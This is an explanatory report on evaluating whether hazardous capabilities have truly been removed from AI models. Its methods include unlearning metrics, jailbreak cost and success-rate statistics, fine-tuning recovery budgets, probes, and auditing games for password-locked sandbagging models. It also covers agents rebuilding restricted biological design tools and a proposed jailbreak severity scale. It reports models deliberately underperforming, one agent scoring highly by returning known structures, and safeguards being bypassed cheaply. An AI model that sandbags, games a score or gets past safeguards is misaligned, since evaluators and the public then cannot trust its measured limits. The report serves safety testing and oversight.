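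The comparison also has to limit side effects, since a badly damaged model loses the targeted facts along with everything else. *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) compared unlearned models only if they answered no more than 15% of questions about the forgotten facts, kept at least 80% of their accuracy on other facts, and did not become much worse at predicting general text. Gradient difference, a common unlearning method, never met all three conditions.

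### Questions, tasks and expert attacks

Scores on test questions are the weakest evidence that a capability stays removed, because a low score shows only that the model doesn't answer correctly when asked in the usual way. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls this behavioral suppression and distinguishes it from weakening the knowledge inside the model and from true forgetting. It classes most gradient-based unlearning methods as suppression, which holds only against people who send ordinary prompts.

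Rewording the test questions can reveal a safeguard that depends on particular phrases. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) argues that the skills a model learns from a set of documents can go well beyond the documents themselves, and that suppressed knowledge can return when a user paraphrases a question. But a model can pass this test too and still contain the facts. Kaleem built models in which the facts had certainly survived, and they did about as badly on reworded questions as a model that had never learned them.

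Open-ended tasks measure what a model can do with its knowledge. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes ABC-Bench, which gives AI agents practical tasks and compares them with PhD biologists who have laboratory and programming experience. Frontier models consistently matched or beat the biologists on well-documented technical procedures, but their results were more mixed on tasks that needed creativity. If a treated model failed such tasks and the full model passed them, the removal would have affected practical ability as well as recall. The treated model might still succeed if a user could help it past the step where it got stuck.

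Expert adversarial testing adds people who try to defeat the safeguard and change their approach when an attempt fails. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) used the same test on four frontier models to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test, but bypassing the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 cost less than $300 per model. This is useful outside evidence for Fable 5 because the attack tests Anthropic published at launch covered only cybersecurity.

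A price is more informative than a simple pass because it can be compared with what an attacker might be willing to pay. However, it applies to the complete product, including its classifiers, rather than to the model alone. Fable 5's result is evidence that the block held against these testers in July, but it has no bearing on how the same weights would perform if someone stole them.

### What no successes in 300 attempts can show

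Testers often report that they made many attempts and none succeeded. If every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and no attempt affects another, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a run of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of attempts, which also gives 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that. Testers would need about 30,000 failures in a row to bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000.

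Even a rate of 1% could be too high for a serious hazard. Someone who made another 300 independent attempts at that rate would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, shows that such rates occur in current models. It reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons as 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. At 1.4%, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts would be:

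1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰ ≈ 76%

The assumption behind all these figures doesn't hold for determined users. They study each failure, drop approaches that don't work and share the ones that do, so a later attempt can be much more likely to succeed than an earlier one. Once someone finds a reliable bypass, the success rate for everyone who knows it may jump from nearly zero to nearly 100%.

The testers' attempts may not be independent either. If 300 prompts are variations on ten ideas, and the variations of each idea succeed or fail together, the testers have effectively made only ten attempts. The upper bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. A test report should therefore describe how varied the attempts were and how much time the testers had to adapt. If any attempt succeeded, the effort before the first success is more useful than the average success rate.

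### Fine-tuning with a stated budget

Testers retrain the model and measure how much of the removed capability returns, because prompting can't reveal everything the model's weights contain. Published studies have used very different amounts of retraining.

| Study | What the developers tried to remove | Retraining | When it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and colleagues | Virology | 2 documents | At a fixed limit |
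| Proud and Fram | The programming language Perl | 8 examples | At a fixed limit |
| Łucki and colleagues | Hazardous biology | 10 examples from other subjects | At a fixed limit |
| Che and colleagues | Hazardous biology | Up to 128 examples | At a fixed limit |
| Roland and colleagues | Virology and three other subjects | About 0.5 million tokens per subject | At a fixed limit, counting the best result |
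| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | 0.1–2.1 million tokens | When the model matched an unfiltered one |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | 13–92 million tokens of biology | When the model matched an ordinary one |
| *Deep Ignorance* | Hazardous biology | 305 million tokens | At a fixed limit |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | Up to 1.3 billion tokens | At a fixed limit, with checks along the way |

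A test with little training data can show that a removal method is weak, as the studies with eight or ten examples did, but it can't show that a method is strong. Shilov and colleagues needed 13 million tokens of biology text to undo RMU and 92 million to undo localization. If they had stopped at 10 million, neither model would have fully recovered, and both methods would have seemed to withstand the attack.

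The fixed budget used by Roland and colleagues was suitable for comparing methods, which was its purpose, but it was tiny in money terms. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. For their model with 800 million parameters, one pass through the retraining sample therefore needs:

6 × 800 million × 0.5 million = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, or 0.0024 exaFLOPs

At the chip speed and rental price in the protein study, this costs less than one cent, or about five cents for the largest model, which has 5 billion parameters. An attacker would normally repeat the process with different settings, but every hundred runs on the largest model would cost only about five dollars.

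Ideally, testers would keep retraining the model with the capability removed until it matches one that kept it, and publish its score at several points along the way. Readers could then see how much of the capability an attacker could recover on a given budget. That budget should include suitable data and skilled labor as well as chip rental. Even then, a pass applies only to the kinds of retraining the testers tried.

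### Retesting after ordinary updates

Developers and their customers keep training models for harmless reasons, which can unintentionally restore part of a removed capability. Maiwald and colleagues trained their largest filtered protein model further, using only laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. Its score for predicting mutations in viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model.

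The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which finished 0.091 ahead of the filtered one. Filtering therefore still made a clear difference between two equally trained models, but the filtered model's absolute ability had risen close to the level the filter was meant to prevent. A safety threshold based on absolute ability would need a new test after every such update.

Commercial models also go through a lot of training after pretraining, including instruction tuning, which teaches a base model to follow requests. A test of the base model can therefore be out of date before the product is released. Passing a retest shows only that the removal survived that update, so the model needs to be tested again after each one.

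### Supplying documents and tools

*Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models can use hazardous information that appears in the prompt, so a test without documents may overstate how well filtering works. Protein models that look up related sequences while running could have the same problem. Maiwald and colleagues did not test such models but warn that filtering may be less effective for them.

A good test would give the same documents, search tools and software to the treated model, the full model and a less capable public model. The removal would still hinder users who had good sources if the treated model did much worse than the full one, but not if the two did equally well. Comparing the treated model with the less capable one would show how much the treated model's general reasoning adds to the documents.

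Passing a test in which the model has documents and tools is strong evidence that the capability stays removed, because most serious users will have both. The result still depends on which documents the testers chose, and a better source may appear soon after.

### Trials with people

The most direct test is whether people achieve more with the model than without it. Researchers could randomly assign participants to use the treated model, the full model, or only the internet for a harmless task that needs similar skills. If the full model's users outperformed the internet group but the treated model's users did not, this would be good evidence that the removal had reduced the practical help the model gives.

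Anthropic's trials for Mythos 5 measured people's performance with a model that had no public safeguards. The trials show what a removal would have to take away, but not how well it would work, because no group used a version with capabilities removed.

These trials are expensive, so they tend to be small, and a small trial can easily miss a real effect. If ten novices all fail a task with the treated model, the 95% upper bound on the success rate for similar novices is about 26%, by the same calculation as before. The people who would cause harm may also have more experience, more time or stronger motivation than the participants.

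No trial can safely use the dangerous task, so every result depends on the assumption that the harmless substitute is similar enough. Simpler measurements have the same weakness. Maiwald and colleagues point out that no benchmark yet links a protein model's score to the ability to cause harm.

### Is the capability absent or only hidden?

Retraining tests like the one by Deeb and Roger can reveal hidden knowledge, but they take time and alter the model. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of that knowledge inside the network. Until recently, they had little way to check whether those signs were reliable, because nobody knew for certain what an unlearned model still contained.

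Kaleem solved this with invented facts. He gave each of 156 fictional people a birth city from a list of 12 real ones, and taught two small models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B, the facts about 108 of them. He then made some versions that had never learned about 48 of those people, and others that had learned about them but then had unlearning applied only to the upper layers. The lower layers were unchanged, so the facts were still there.

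Kaleem compared the versions on a scale where 0.5 means a measure can't tell two models apart and 1 means it separates them perfectly. Ordinary and reworded questions scored only 0.51 to 0.58 at distinguishing hidden facts from absent ones. Measures based on the network's internals, or on how quickly it relearned, scored between 0.65 and 1.00. One of these was a probe, a simple classifier trained to read the city from the model's internal signals.

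These measures disagreed when Kaleem applied them to real unlearning methods. After RMU or NPO, probes found no more trace of the birth cities than in a model that had never learned them. But when he retrained the unlearned models on half of the forgotten people, they recovered the other half's birth cities much better than the model that had never learned them. A clean probe result is therefore not enough to show that the knowledge is gone.

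The measure that caught every unlearned model was the probability it gave to the correct city. A model that has never heard of a person has no reason to avoid that person's real birthplace. The unlearned models avoided it strongly. Even with RMU, which had the smallest effect, the correct city was typically about 2,400 times less likely than in the never-taught model:

difference in log-probability = 7.8, and e^7.8 ≈ 2,400

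This test takes few resources and needs no access to the weights, but it needs a comparison model that was never taught the material and a provider that reveals output probabilities, which many have stopped doing. Kaleem's models were also very small and the facts were single words, so knowledge of a real subject may leave a different trace.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a police technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones and looks for a stronger reaction. The method gives a model a question with several possible answers and uses the model's internal signals to identify which answer it favors. In eight models instructed to answer wrongly, this recovered the correct answer 70–87% of the time. When the models lacked the knowledge to answer, the rate was 28–40%, compared with 25% for guessing.

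The signal also survived in models that other researchers had trained to hide their abilities. After unlearning with RMU or NPO, it fell to the level seen on questions the model can't answer. This need not contradict the retraining studies, because Dingeto uses "erasure" for knowledge that no prompt can bring back, and accepts that light fine-tuning may restore some of it. The test is therefore good at detecting an ability that a jailbreak or password might unlock. It is less useful for open-weight models, because users can retrain them. A developer could also train a model to defeat the test.

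*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people can detect abilities that someone has deliberately hidden in a model. "Sandbagging" means that a model performs below its real ability in an evaluation, and the researchers note that shallow unlearning could cause it by accident. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. Another team had to identify those two.

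The detecting team spent up to 160 person-hours without retraining the models and classified only one of the five models correctly. With retraining and up to 80 more hours, it got two right. Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of every model that was hiding an ability, but the team still did badly because this training sometimes improved honest models too.

This is more encouraging for a removal claim than the team's score suggests, because a tester doesn't need to decide why a model performs badly. The tester only needs to retrain it and compare the result with a model that was never taught the ability and has had the same retraining. Taylor and colleagues caution that a password may be easier to overcome than other ways of hiding an ability, and that ten models across two games are too few to estimate a detection rate.

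### Building a substitute

Even a durable removal may offer little protection if people can get the same help elsewhere. Some developers of biological design tools, for example, restrict access to them or leave dangerous data out. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, warns that AI agents may increasingly be able to approximate restricted tools from public papers, data and software. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, raises the same concern about agents that help people modify or build such tools.

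The UK's AI Security Institute and SecureBio measured this in October 2026. Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBAIT*, asked four AI models to rebuild parts of three design tools. Each agent worked without internet access for 12 hours on one modest AI chip. It received training data and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool. The researchers scored the result against the original:

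fidelity = score of the rebuilt tool ÷ score of the original tool

ProteinMPNN, from 2022, proposes amino acid sequences for a protein of a given shape. RFdiffusion3, from 2025, generates protein structures and is the most complex of the three. The third tool, which the researchers did not name, designs small molecules, and its code is private. The table shows the best of three attempts with the full paper.

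| AI model | Molecule tool | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.4% | 112.5% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 94.1% | Copied known structures |
| Kimi K3 | 100.2% | 97.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 100.1% | 82.4% | 54.7% |

The average attempt cost $12.73 for the molecule tool, $19.22 for ProteinMPNN and $31.24 for RFdiffusion3. Withholding the full paper reduced average fidelity for ProteinMPNN only from 92.2% to 84.5%. The researchers also tried to test Fable 5, but it refused. Kimi K3 has open weights, so someone could still use an agent for this work if a hosted model refused.

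An agent can score above 100% without building a better tool, because each score covers one narrow function and the agents concentrated on it. For the molecule tool, the score was the share of outputs that were chemically valid, which is a minimal requirement for a useful drug design. No agent convincingly rebuilt RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highly by returning known protein structures from a list, and the best designs from Opus 5 lacked a common structural element that nearly all the original tool's designs contain.

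Memory may explain some of the success. An automated check found clear signs in 7 of 72 attempts that the agent had recalled details missing from the materials it received, and suggestive signs in 17 more. Most of these involved ProteinMPNN, whose code has been public for years.

The agents also received the training data, which an attacker might have to find. The study is therefore a fair test of whether keeping code private protects a tool, but a weaker test of whether restricting data does. Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that controls on data deserve more study. For now, a developer that removes a function from a small biological tool should test what resources an agent needs to rebuild it, as well as what someone needs to retrain the original.

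The effect of removal also depends on which other models are available. Removing a capability from a new model changes little if a freely available model already gives equally good help. Removal could matter a great deal if the new model would have been the best available, at least until another developer catches up. Evaluators should therefore date the comparison and list the models they compared.

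### Scoring how serious a bypass is

Anthropic built this comparison into a scale for rating jailbreaks, which it proposed after the government acted on a bypass of Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic outlined four criteria when it announced the model's return, and published a fuller draft soon afterwards. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that the proposal follows the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws.

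| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools offer the same help | The output greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | The method works on one narrow target | The method works on many kinds of task |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | An attack works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the method takes months of specialist work | The method is already public |

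The scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Reviewers may raise the calculated level, for example if a narrow method reveals one extremely dangerous flaw, but may not lower it.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before then would have been serious, but the same output today would score zero for capability gain because every security scanner detects the flaw.

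In November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed its own CVSS-style system. It rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, so it keeps the main ideas of Anthropic's draft.

One objection is that scoring capability gain requires judgment, and the developer has a commercial interest in a low score. The June bypass shows how much these judgments can differ. Anthropic considered it minor because weaker models could do the same work, while *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, says it apparently gave researchers information useful for cyberattacks. A shared scale would have made it easier to see where the two assessments disagreed, but someone independent would still have had to resolve the disagreement.

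The moving baseline also means that if every leading model gains the same dangerous ability, a jailbreak of any one of them scores low, even though the total danger has grown. Scoring this way is reasonable for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it would be a poor way to decide whether the world is safe enough. Discoverability can also change overnight, since a secret method scores low until someone publishes it.

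Anthropic's draft covers only cybersecurity, but its criteria could be adapted to capability removal. A tester could rate a restored capability by how much it adds to what other available models can do, how many tasks it covers and how much work the restoration took. Breadth may deserve less weight in biology, where a narrow bypass could reach the one topic an attacker needs. For an open-weight model, discoverability would be at its highest as soon as one person shared a restored copy.

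### What a defensible claim contains

"This model can't help with biological weapons" is too broad for any of these tests to support. A defensible claim names the capability, the access an attacker has, the budget, the testers and the date. A hypothetical example would be:

*In November 2026, an outside laboratory with a full copy of the release version spent $20,000 on computing and used 500 million tokens of relevant text. On a private test of virology troubleshooting, the retrained model did no better than a never-taught model after the same retraining.*

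The claim would not cover chemistry, a budget of $200,000 or next year's version. For a hosted model, the developer would need a different claim, based on prompt attacks and the hours or money they took. In either case, the developer should also report what legitimate users lost through the removal and which other public models already have the capability.

Developers now publish parts of such claims, including question scores, trials with experts and some results of attacks on their safeguards. Moonshot has compared versions of a frontier model with and without capability removal, but only for hacking. SecureBio has tested an OpenAI model with its biology safeguards on and off. Gray Swan publishes jailbreak success rates for 54 models, with separate figures for biology and chemistry, and keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them.

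Government testers publish some of the strongest evidence. The AI Security Institute, for example, has contributed to the protein retraining study, the sandbagging games and *ReproBAIT*. Anthropic has promised the US government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards for independent testing, but it did not promise that the results would be public.

No developer or government appears to have published a test of whether retraining restores a removed biology or chemistry capability in a frontier model, with a stated budget and a comparison model that was never taught the capability. There also appears to be no published trial in which people used a frontier model with such a capability removed.
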